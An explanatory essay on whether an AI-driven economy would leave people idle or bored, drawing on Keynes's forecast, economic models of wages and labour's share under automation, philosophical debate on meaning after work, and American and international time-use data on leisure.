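# Could an AI economy leave people with too little to do? The evidence on work, leisure, boredom and attention

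## What is the worry about having too little to do?

For at least a century, economists and social critics have wondered what people would do with themselves if machines took over most of the work. The worry is that people who have enough to live on without working might be bored, aimless, or absorbed in entertainment they do not much value. This is different from the familiar fear of losing a job and its income. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question, because software that can do office work and robots that can do physical work might in principle remove the need for most human labour.

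### Keynes's forecast

The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its best-known form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which he first delivered as a talk in 1928. When he published it in October 1930, the world was sliding into the Great Depression. He thought the slump would pass, and asked what economic life would be like in a hundred years.

Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high by 2030. A fourfold rise over a century needs growth of only about 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent. Keynes reckoned that technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1 per cent a year, and that the growth of capital (machines, buildings, transport) would add to that. This half of the forecast has been fairly accurate. The economist Jörg Bibow (2024), in *Economic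 Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, judged it roughly right. Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, a summary of Bibow's paper for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the growth of industrialised countries' output since 1930 at four to eight times.

The other half concerned what people would do with the gains. Keynes divided human needs into those we feel whatever our neighbours have, such as food and shelter, and those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He allowed that the second kind may have no limit, but he thought the first kind did, and that once people had met those needs they would prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer.

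This is where the fifteen-hour week comes in, and people often misremember it. Keynes did not offer it as an estimate of how much work the economy would still require. He offered it as a treatment. People would be so used to working that everybody would need to do some work to be contented, so society should spread whatever work was left across as many of them as it could. Working three hours a day, or fifteen a week, might in his view "put off the problem for a great while". (No rich country has come near a fifteen-hour week, perhaps because people preferred more goods to more free time, which is one of six explanations that Bibow considers.)

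Keynes saw leisure itself as a problem. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown" when people who had learned over countless generations to strive no longer had to. As evidence, he pointed to the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, many of whom, he said, no longer found it amusing to cook, clean and mend, but could find nothing more amusing to do. He also pointed to the idle rich in general, most of whom seemed to him to have "failed disastrously" at living without duties or ties. This evidence is weak because it consists of one man's impressions of a narrow social class. Keynes himself expected that ordinary people, with a little more experience, would handle abundance quite differently from the rich of his day.

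Keynes anticipated the modern form of the worry in one detail of the essay. He quoted the traditional epitaph of an old charwoman who hoped to do nothing for ever and ever, and who pictured heaven as a place where others did the singing. He said she looked forward to "listening-in", then the phrase for listening to the radio. He added that life would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing.

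### A recurring fear

Keynes was joining an existing debate. In the United States, George Barton Cutten had published *The threat of leisure* (1926) four years earlier, when trade unions were pressing for a five-day week. The Depression then gave millions of people unwanted free time. Susan Currell's history *The March of Spare Time* describes how reformers, physicians and officials came to see leisure as both a cause of the country's troubles and a cure. They argued over its proper use, and sociologists and reformers condemned gambling, loafing and drinking. Much of this free time belonged to people without jobs, so it is hard to separate any harm done by idleness from the harm done by having no money.

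In *Cybernation* (1962), a report for an American research centre, the social psychologist Donald Michael distinguished the problem of leisure from the problem of unemployment. "Cybernation" was his word for automation and computers taken together. He expected machines to think about as well as most middle-level employees within two decades, which was far too early. He did not expect the resulting leisure to trouble everyone. Well-paid professionals on short hours would study, teach, volunteer and make things. Overworked executives would remain overworked. The unemployed would fill the time between benefit cheques with television, gossip and pottering about the house, but would hardly think of it as leisure. Michael thought the true leisure problem would fall on low-paid workers whose hours had been cut and who could not find a second job. They would have free time but little money, and no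 practice in using that time.

The latest version of this worry comes from the people building the technology. On 19 November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told an investment forum in Washington that work will be "optional". Fox Business quoted his timeline as "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that" (*Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). Musk compared having a job to growing vegetables, which some people do because they enjoy it, even though buying them is easier. In 2024 he had asked whether a person's life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 he again predicted a "universal high income", though *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* noted that he has kept pushing back the date (Fore, 2026).

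People have often feared that machines would leave them with too little to do, and the predicted date keeps getting later, so the fear deserves some suspicion. But this history does not refute it, because earlier machines left people many tasks that no machine could do, and AI developers now want to automate those tasks.

### The argument in five steps

The modern worry differs from Keynes's in one important way. He feared that people would find nothing to do. Many people now fear that they will find something all too easily, on a phone. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

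1. AI removes most of the need for human work.
2. People still receive an income. (Otherwise the problem is poverty, not idleness.)
3. The freed hours become leisure, and other duties do not swallow them.
4. Media built to hold attention take those hours.
5. People are worse off for it.

Any one of these steps can be false while the others are true, and the following sections test them separately. The conclusion depends on all five, which is a reason not to be too confident in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent a step, it is about 8 per cent. The steps can also be partly true, or true only for some people. An economy might need half as much human work as today, and some groups, such as pensioners, already live with an income and no job.

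The worry starts from the claim that AI will remove most of the need for work. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that she shares Musk's view of where automation is heading but doubts his dates, because robots remain expensive and specialised while software gets cheaper. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs will change radically instead. Musk made a similar prediction at a White House event in late September 2026, according to Hilotin (2026) in *Elon Musk*, a report for Gulf News. He said that AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them and would raise the demand for human labour, which is hard to reconcile with a world in which work is a hobby.

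It is easier to assume that people will have enough income than to arrange it. Keynes took for granted that the gains would spread. Musk's universal high income would solve the problem, but Fortune pointed out that he gave no details of how it would work, and the labour economist Samuel Solomon told the magazine that political will is a separate obstacle from technology. An American radio talk, Business Review's *Leisure time crisis*, argued that income is the only problem. If people have enough money, the speaker said, they will fill their free time without difficulty, and a shorter working week comes from the same productivity gains that make higher incomes possible. This reasoning works well for a society that chooses how to divide its gains between pay and time, but less well for Michael's low-paid workers, whose hours fell because an employer needed them less.

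Even if people have enough money, working fewer hours may not give them more leisure. The time can go to caring for a sick parent, a longer commute, housework done to a higher standard or another job. Michael cited evidence that low-paid Americans who got shorter hours tended to look for a second job, which would leave them with no more leisure than before.

Keynes's argument did not include the step about media. Radio and television already filled time in his day and Michael's, but companies can now measure what keeps each person watching and use that to choose what to show them next. Attention capture means winning and holding people's time with a product that profits from it. A good deal of evidence bears on whether such products would take most of the new free time or only a share of it, alongside gardening, sport and friends.

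The remaining claim, that people would be worse off, depends largely on what their new lives are compared with. Someone who leaves a dull job, keeps the same income and spends the day watching videos may be happier than she was at work and still much less happy than she could be. She might also miss her colleagues, however busy she keeps herself. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that people get satisfaction from meaningful relationships and that most of these now come from work.

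### What counts as work, leisure and idle time

To test any of this, researchers have to sort the hours of the day into categories, which they define more strictly than people do in everyday speech. Market work is work done for pay or profit. Home production is unpaid work that keeps a household going, such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. A common test for home production, proposed by the economist Margaret Reid in 1934, is whether the household could pay someone else to do the task. Cooking passes this test, but watching a film for pleasure doesn't, because no one else can enjoy it for you.

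Leisure is what remains after market work, home production, schooling, commuting and personal care such as sleeping and washing. Studies differ on whether playing with a child counts as childcare or leisure, and whether tending a garden counts as home production or leisure. Musk's vegetable grower could count as either, since she produces food she could have bought and does it because she likes it. These differences in classification can shift measured leisure by hours a week, so two studies of the same country can disagree without either being wrong.

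Most of the figures come from time diaries, which record what a person did during one day. In the American Time Use Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has run since 2003, an interviewer telephones one person from each sampled household and goes through the previous day in order, from four in the morning to four the next morning. For each activity, the interviewer notes when it began and ended, where the person was and who else was there. Coders then sort the answers into several hundred categories. In many European surveys, people instead fill in a booklet divided into ten-minute slots, with one column for the main activity and another for anything done at the same time.

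The main advantage of a time diary is that its entries have to add up to twenty-four hours, so an extra hour of one activity means an hour less of something else. When people are asked how many hours they usually work or watch television, they have to estimate, and their estimates can add up to more hours than there are in a week.

Diaries also have two weaknesses that matter here. Recording one day per person gives a sound average for a population but is a poor guide to any individual's habits, since someone who watched no television on Tuesday may have watched six hours on Wednesday. Diaries also record overlapping activities poorly. Someone who glances at a phone forty times during dinner will probably report an hour of dinner, and a survey that records only the main activity will show no phone use.

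Idle time is narrower than leisure. It is time in which a person is doing nothing in particular, with no task or pastime under way. A Sunday football match is leisure but not idle time, while staring out of the window is both. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged in something satisfying and being unable to. An ordinary diary records what people do, so it can show idle time but not boredom, which is a feeling.

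Idleness and boredom are different, though people often treat them as one. Somebody lying on a beach may be idle and content, while a guard watching a row of monitors is at work and may be very bored. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1964) conflated the two in *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*. He predicted that by 2014 mankind would suffer badly from a "disease of boredom", and blamed a society of "enforced leisure". Yet most of the people in his forecast have jobs tending machines, and only a lucky few do creative work. They suffer from dull work at least as much as from free time.

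Keynes's well-to-do wives are a similar case. They could still have cooked and mended, but on his account they could not bring themselves to care about those tasks or anything else, so more tasks would not have helped them much. An endless supply of video would have filled nearly all their idle time, but it would not necessarily have cured their boredom.

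## Would an AI economy leave anything that people need to do?

Whether paid work would survive in an AI economy is a separate question from whether any human effort, paid or unpaid, would still serve a purpose. People may need their jobs for the wages even if the economy would produce almost as much without their work. And even if the economy no longer needed anyone's work, people may still have children to raise, their health to look after and friends to see. Economists have mostly written about paid work, and philosophers about unpaid effort.

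### What a worker would be worth

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages under two assumptions. The first is that computers, and machines they control, can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. The second is that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo's answer depends on whether work is a bottleneck or accessory. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either ever more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. His likely examples include feeding people, producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Work is accessory if output can grow forever while both the quantity and the price of that work stay within limits. He suggests that this category includes the arts, hospitality, fine dining, the work of academic economists, and perhaps the courts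 and religious organisations.

In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialise in whatever they are least bad at compared with machines and trade for the rest. Economists often use that principle to reassure people about automation. But in the model the number of workers is fixed, while computing power keeps growing. If people alone delivered goods, deliveries would stay at the same level while everything else expanded, and it would soon be worth using computing power for deliveries too. Only accessory work can be left entirely to people, because the economy can grow without more of it.

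Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, Restrepo's equation for total output becomes a simple sum:

output = A × (computing power + the computing equivalent of all workers)

A worker's computing equivalent is the computing power it would take to replace her in the most computing-intensive work she can do. Before this point, machines and people can multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable. Afterwards, their outputs only add together. Her wage is then her computing equivalent times A, the amount that one unit of computing power produces. No employer would pay more for her than for the computing power that could replace her. People who do accessory work that has not been automated earn less, because there are already more than enough of them.

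An example shows how this affects labour's share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay. Imagine an economy with 100 workers, where the computing power to replace any one of them costs $50,000 a year.

| Income from computing | Total wages | Wage per worker | Labour's share | Output lost if half the workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
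| $45 million | $5 million | $50,000 | 10% | 5% |
| $495 million | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| $4,995 million | $5 million | $50,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Nobody's pay falls, and everyone who wants a job can have one. But by the last row, the economy is 1,000 times as large as total wages. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working, "no one would notice". Almost all income goes to the owners of the computers, so he suggests paying everyone a dividend or treating computing power as a partly public resource, like land.

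Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, which would raise total output. A competitive market would already have made any change that raised output, so he concludes that the group's earnings could not fall below their earlier level. He notes that this argument fails if the AI economy uses up a finite resource that workers also need. That is a large exception, because data centres and people both need land and energy.

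Other writers expect wages to fall. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, an essay for the AI automation company Mechanize, predict that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to live on. They still expect most people to become much better off, because wages are only one source of income. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour "economically redundant" once a machine that can replace a worker costs less than keeping that worker alive. This could happen quickly if costs kept halving every two years, since a $1 billion machine would then cost $1,000 after about forty years. They think redundancy is likely if machines become ever better than people at turning energy and raw materials into output, which is close to the case Restrepo's argument leaves out.

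The years before Restrepo's long run may also look very different from it. Wages change gradually if computing power is scarce, as machines take over one task after another. But if computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is working out how to automate each task, wages can drop suddenly for some people, while others earn far more than before for a while because their work is the last that anyone learns to automate.

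### Would people still pay for people?

Restrepo treats hospitality and the arts as a minor part of the economy, but the Chicago economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that a large part of the economy could move into what he calls the "relational sector". This is work in which the customer pays partly for the human being who does it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and crafts.

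Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. People can eat only so much, so as food became cheap they spent more of their income on other things, and workers moved into the industries that made those things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. If AI makes most goods cheap, he expects spending to shift again, towards human attention and things with a known maker. He thinks demand for these is hard to satisfy, because people want what others have and want it more when others cannot get it.

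Imas offers several kinds of evidence. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, and found that being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of a print made with AI. After years of automating its coffee shops, Starbucks decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

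The print experiment shows that people find it hard to think of an AI image as exclusive, but not that a patient would prefer a human nurse to a better mechanical one. Imas adds that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But machines cannot yet do most of those jobs, so the figure is a poor measure of how many customers would insist on a person if they had the choice.

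Korinek and Juelfs discuss the same possibility under the name "nostalgic jobs", with priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They argue that such jobs would survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does the job as well or better, and have enough income to pay for human service. That preference is hard to defend when a human judge makes more mistakes than the machine. Restrepo similarly doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired.

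The economist Philip Trammell gives the fullest reply to this line of thought in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how little it would take for Imas's side to be right. Suppose that people's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods (K) and human services (L) like this:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so the assumptions don't favour human services. But each extra machine-made good is worth less than the one before, and prices depend on the value of the last unit, so people with plenty of goods will pay more for a human service than for another machine-made good. If the supply of human services stays at one unit per person, labour's share of spending is about 12 per cent with two units of machine-made goods, 52 per cent with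 five, and 99 per cent with ten.

Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero, mainly because inventors keep creating new goods that people want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their further income on singers. Yet singers today earn almost none of that income, because people spend it on new goods such as cars and phones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent. Intelligent machines could invent new goods faster than people ever have.

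Trammell also points out that human services take up the customer's time. A dull play takes up an evening even when the ticket is free, and that evening becomes more valuable as other entertainment improves. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and he expects they would not switch back even if the human driver charged nothing.

Imas and Trammell both draw on work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. He also found that labour's share of national income has fallen despite this, because new technology has kept creating more uses for capital. Imas concedes that labour's share may fall further, but thinks the spending pattern suggests that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell replied in a comment under Imas's essay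 that today's billionaires tell us little about how people would spend in a much richer economy. Someone in medieval England with forty times the average income might have been about as rich as an American on $40,000 today, but his budget would have been a poor guide to the American's spending because so many new goods have appeared since.

Trammell's historical argument is the more convincing of the two as a forecast of labour's share, but for the worry about idleness, the share matters less than the number of hours people work. As the table above shows, every worker can keep a job while labour's share falls to almost nothing. The limit on human services would be closer to Trammell's point about time, because an hour of therapy takes an hour of the client's time as well as the therapist's. If everyone worked thirty hours a week at one-to-one services, everyone would also have to spend thirty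 hours a week receiving them. A teacher or a singer can serve many people at once, but then the economy needs fewer teachers and singers. This limit doesn't apply to handmade goods, since a tailor may spend forty hours on a suit that takes the customer two fittings.

Employers may not protect this kind of work either. The sociologist Allison Pugh talked with and observed more than 100 therapists, teachers, doctors, chaplains and others whose jobs depend on close personal contact. Eisenberg reports in *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us* that Pugh found automation and the drive for efficiency were already eroding this work. Patients and students may value attention that hospitals and schools have little reason to pay for. Where such jobs survive, Collier expects in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* that people will get them through personal connections, which would be an uncomfortable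 way to distribute the remaining work.

### Who should stop working, and how much?

Even where a job remains, a person might be better off without it. In Korinek and Juelfs's basic model, a person values income and free time, and needs some minimum income to survive. Whether she should work depends on how much she can earn and on her unearned income, such as dividends or a payment from the state. If the two together fall short of the minimum, she dies. If they reach it but her unearned income alone does not, she has to work. If she can live on her unearned income alone, she should work only if her pay is above a threshold, the pay that just makes up for the first bit of free time she gives up. The threshold rises with her unearned income, because the richer she is, the less she gains from another dollar.

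Suppose someone needs $10,000 a year to survive and would earn $50,000 if she worked every available hour. Suppose also that she values each doubling of her free time as much as each doubling of her income above the minimum. With no unearned income, she does best to work 60 per cent of the available hours. At the same wage, an unearned income of $30,000 lowers that to 30 per cent, and with $60,000 she does best not to work at all.

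Korinek and Juelfs then ask how a planner who wanted the greatest total wellbeing would divide work among people who differ in how much they can produce. The planner would give everyone the same income and assign most of the work to the most productive. As machines produced more, the least productive would stop working first, because they enjoy an hour of free time as much as anyone else and society loses less when they take it. Eventually even the most productive would stop. Oddly, the least productive would end up better off than everyone else, with the same income and more free time.

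This is an ideal, and Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that it ignores incentives. A surgeon whose income stayed the same whether or not she operated might well prefer to stay at home. Korinek and Juelfs use the ideal to criticise welfare systems that force people with low earning power to work for their benefits. It also shows how far an unregulated market could fall short of the best outcome. The typical American family's wealth covers only about two years of its income. Without some new source of income, most people would have to keep working long after their work had stopped mattering to anyone else, and if wages fell below subsistence, they could not survive even by working.

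The answer changes if people get more from a job than pay. Korinek and Juelfs add benefits such as structure, identity and meaning to their model, and find that someone who values these enough should go on working even if she produces nothing of value. They suspect that the benefits are smaller for most people. They cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide did not feel engaged in their work, and suggest that a payment smaller than their wages would fully compensate such workers for losing their jobs. The survey is weak evidence for this, because people who don't feel engaged in their work may still depend on it for company and a reason to get up.

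People can also misjudge what work does for them. Korinek and Juelfs describe a man who spends his days alone and would be happier in a job with regular hours and colleagues. They describe another who thinks he needs his work but would be happier at home with his family. The state might have reason to subsidise work for the first man and discourage it for the second, but it would have to be able to tell them apart. Korinek and Juelfs think that in the long run it would be better to provide company and structure in some other way than to preserve useless jobs that provide them.

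How a society divides the remaining work could matter as much as how much of it remains. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, made this point in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). If AI cut total working hours by 40 per cent, he argues, the result could be 40 per cent unemployment, which sounds like a catastrophe, or a three-day week for everyone, which sounds wonderful. Tabarrok thinks that governments have more control over how work is shared than over how much of it AI removes, and could, for example, declare an "AI dividend" and add public holidays. He points out that annual working hours in the United States have fallen by about 40 per cent since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment.

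The arithmetic is right, but hours of work are not all interchangeable. If AI replaced translators and not electricians, a three-day week for electricians would create vacancies that translators could not fill without years of training. Employers may also use the time they save to get more work done. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, as saying that he had cut eight hours of work to two and could now get twenty hours' worth done.

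Korinek and Juelfs's planner might not choose the three-day week. With incomes equal, the planner would let the least productive people stop working completely, which would look a lot like mass unemployment. Sharing the work makes more sense if a job provides something people cannot easily get elsewhere and three days a week is enough to provide it. Keynes assumed much the same when he proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible.

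### Would any effort still have a point?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the easier problem. According to a review by Bayesian Investor (2024), he observes that nobody sees it as a failure that retirees and children don't work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) is more interested in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

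The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's central distinction between "shallow redundancy" and "deep redundancy". In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all paid work. Bostrom's answer is a culture of leisure, in which schools and customs prepare people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation. In deep redundancy, machines can also do better almost anything that people do for themselves. Much of what people do in their free time has a practical aim, such as exercising to stay fit or studying to gain knowledge. Bostrom imagines brain editing that installs knowledge without study and tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, so that anyone who still went for a run would need a reason other than fitness.

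Parenting is his most provocative example. The Independent quotes him as saying that an advanced AI could be "a perfect parent substitute", in which case parents who insisted on "DIY parenting" would be slightly harming their child. Chace's summary of the book also lists shopping, gardening and collecting antiques as activities that could come to feel pointless.

Deep redundancy would require technology far more advanced than that needed to automate most jobs, and The Independent says it could be years or millennia away. Until then, people without jobs would still have to exercise and bring up their children. A milder version could arrive much sooner, since good translation software already removes one of the reasons for learning a language. The argument about parenting is also incomplete, because it treats care as a service that improves with the provider's skill. A child may want her own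 father to read to her at bedtime even though someone else reads better.

One reply is that people do not need a practical reason to make an effort. The philosopher Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a book about games. On his account, a game has a goal that players could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and players accept the rules because they make the game possible. Golfers would therefore still have a reason to play even if a machine could put the ball in the hole every time. Suits concluded that in a world where people had everything they needed, games would be what was left to do.

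Bostrom relies on a similar idea. Climbers could already take a helicopter to the top of a mountain, and they choose not to because that would defeat the purpose. But Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a discussion of his book, argues that part of the appeal of weight-lifting is that nobody knows in advance who will be good at it. If scientists could read each person's potential from their genes and calculate the perfect training programme, the winner would be whoever missed the fewest sessions. Sports in which rivals have to outguess each other should keep more of their appeal, though the review also raises the concern that wealthy competitors could buy better bodies.

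Suits saw a different difficulty. Near the end of his book, the main character has a vision of people who cannot bear to think that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. The handmade houses would fit well into Imas's relational sector. Whether the builders are doing real work or playing a game without admitting it may depend on whether anyone else wants the houses.

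The philosopher John Danaher has defended both sides of this question. In *Will life be worth living in a world without work?* (2017), he welcomed the end of work but feared machines would also cut the connection between what people do and what goes well in the world. Someone who hopes to cure a disease wants the patients to recover, so an equally difficult game would not satisfy her. He therefore hoped people would integrate more closely with their technology so that they could keep contributing. Two years later, in *Automation and Utopia*, he preferred a life built around games and other low-stakes pursuits, where people could still develop skills, achieve things and enjoy each other's company.

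Part of the disagreement is about whether a good life has to be useful. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to bring about something of value. He accepts that, on this theory, life after deep redundancy would lack an important kind of meaning. But he argues that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than they have now. He also thinks that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton finds the discussion valuable but incomplete, because Bostrom never says how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, so nobody can tell whether people would be better off overall.

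Another reply is that some things are worth having only from a particular person. The Independent mentions a child's drawing for her parents, which a machine's more skilful picture could not replace. Arena, in an essay on the book, describes Bostrom's "gift of purpose", which a friend gives by needing you, personally, to do something. Astral Codex Ten describes a contrived version in which one person commits to being sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a reason to go. Bostrom also suggests keeping up traditions and rituals. If a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, for example, a machine could not do that for them.

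There are plenty of less contrived cases. Only the person who did wrong can apologise for it, and an invitation to dinner means something because the friend could have spent the evening elsewhere. These goods do not depend on people being better than machines at anything, so no advance in AI would make them pointless. They might not fill a week, though. Most people spend little time apologising, and Chace notes that even parenting would occupy only a small part of a very long life.

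## Did a century of rising productivity bring more free time?

Machines have already taken over much human work, so the past century provides a partial test of Keynes's forecast. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) reports that an hour of work in the United States produced 5.6 times as much by the mid-2000s as in 1930. That increase is within the range Keynes expected for 2030. Americans used most of the gain to buy more rather than to work less, and economists still disagree about how much extra leisure they got.

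### Where the shorter working week went

Between 1900 and 2005, the average work week of Americans with jobs fell from 53 hours to under 38. That drop overstates the gain in leisure, because the averages leave out everyone without a job, and a larger share of the population had one by 2005. Among all Americans aged 14 and over, Ramey and Francis find that market work fell by less than five hours a week, from 27.7 to 23.0.

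Average hours of market work rose slightly among people aged 25 to 54, as women's weekly hours rose from 7.9 to 26.1 while men's fell from 49.4 to 36.8. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 did nearly eighteen fewer hours of market work a week, but nearly eighteen more hours of schoolwork.

Ramey and Francis assume that personal care takes 77 of the 168 hours in a week. For people aged 14 and over, they divide up the week like this (rounding accounts for gaps of 0.1):

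| Hours a week | 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Market work | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| School | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Commuting | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Home production | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 40.6 |

The total time spent on unpaid household work barely changed, because men did more of it as women did less. Ramey and Francis estimate that leisure rose by only four or five hours a week over the century. That is an increase of about 10 per cent, while real wages grew by 820 per cent.

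The gain also went mostly to people outside the main working years. Americans aged 25 to 54 had 32.5 hours of leisure a week in 1900, 37.1 in 1980 and 32.2 in 2005, while those aged 65 and over gained 14 hours. Longer lives added more leisure. At age 14, people born in 1890 could expect to live another 47 years, and those born in 2000 another 64. Lifetime leisure therefore rose by 48 per cent, although its share of a lifetime rose only from about 24 to 26 per cent.

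The early figures are uncertain because nobody ran a national time diary survey in 1900. When Ramey and Francis combined five extreme assumptions that all reduced leisure, their estimate for the start of the century fell by three hours a week. Extreme assumptions in the other direction would raise it by at least two. The true gain in leisure since then could therefore be nearer two hours a week or nearer seven, but neither is close to what Keynes predicted.

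### The dispute over American leisure since 1965

Researchers have much better data from 1965 onwards but have disagreed about those years too. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, linked five national time diary surveys and found that between 1965 and 2003 men gained roughly 6–9 hours of leisure a week and women 4–8. Men gained mainly by doing less market work, and women by doing less home production. In an earlier draft, Aguiar and Hurst compared the gain to an extra 5–10 weeks of holiday a year.

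The economist Valerie Ramey went back to the same surveys and found a much smaller increase. Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, put it at 1–4 hours for men and 3–5 for women. Aguiar and Hurst had used four definitions of leisure, from narrow to broad, and Ramey corrected each one. For men and women together, her calculations give these gains:

| What counts as leisure | Gain as Aguiar and Hurst define it | Gain after Ramey's changes |
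|---|---|---|
| Socialising, entertainment, relaxing, sport, gardening and pets | 4.7 hours | 3.4 hours |
| All of that, plus sleep, meals and personal care | 5.7 hours | 2.1 hours |
| All of that, plus child care | 7.5 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Everything except market work and home production | 8.3 hours | 4.0 hours |

Ramey's most important correction concerns meals and coffee breaks at work. Aguiar and Hurst counted these as market work in the 1965 data, where they came to 2.3 hours a week. By 2003, the survey's coders were recording an ordinary lunch break as eating and drinking, so someone whose lunch break hadn't changed would seem to have exchanged work for leisure. When Ramey excluded meals and breaks from market work in every year, the decline in market work shrank from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2.

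She found a similar problem with gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst treated as leisure. The earlier surveys recorded chores such as raking leaves and cleaning pools separately, but the 2003 survey combined them with gardening. As a result, the time people appeared to spend on gardens and pets jumped from 0.6 hours a week in 1993 to 1.7 in 2003.

Child care is harder to settle because researchers disagree about what leisure means. Aguiar and Hurst included it in their broader definitions because hardly anyone pays others to raise their children entirely, so paid care can only partly replace a parent's time. Ramey pointed out that households can pay for child care, so it counts as home production under Margaret Reid's test, but she also considered how much people enjoyed each activity. In a 1985 survey that asked Americans to rate activities from 0 to 10, playing with children scored 8.8, and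 she kept it as leisure. General child care scored 6.4, below paid work at 7.0, so she moved it to home production along with caring for other adults. She also moved gardening, although it scored 7.1, because the 2003 data combined it with yard work, which scored 5.0.

The corrections for lunch and yard work are hard to dispute, since recoding an activity does not give anyone more free time. A parent who enjoys bathing a baby might reasonably reject Ramey's treatment of child care, but would still have to accept that the largest estimates are too high. Aguiar and Hurst can argue in response that their estimates leave out some leisure. They exclude retired people, who have more leisure and live longer than they used to. Diary surveys also tend to miss holidays, because interviewers cannot reach people who are away. The surveys also record web browsing at the office as work.

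Most of the increase in leisure in Aguiar and Hurst's figures came between 1965 and 1975, and most of their measures changed little after 1985, as the academic blog Crooked Timber (2007) pointed out. On Ramey's corrected version of the second definition in the table, people had less leisure in 2003 than in 1975. Computers and the internet spread through offices during those years, but free time did not obviously increase.

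Both sides agree that leisure became more unequal. Even after Ramey's corrections, men who had not finished high school gained about seven hours a week between 1965 and 2003, while men with college degrees lost about four. Changes in who belongs to each group could explain some of this, since far fewer Americans lacked a high school diploma in 2003 than in 1965. But Aguiar and Hurst found that the gap between people with a lot of leisure and people with little had widened across the whole population.

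### Hours of work around the world

The United States may be a poor guide to other countries. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) calls the country's post-war record a striking exception. In 25 countries, most of them rich, Boppart and Krusell found that hours of market work per person had fallen by a little under half a per cent a year since 1870, or by about half over 150 years. American hours per person held steady after the war only because a growing share of the population took jobs. They conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but wrong about how much. If hours fell by 0.45 per cent a year, a forty-hour week would take almost 220 years to shrink to fifteen hours.

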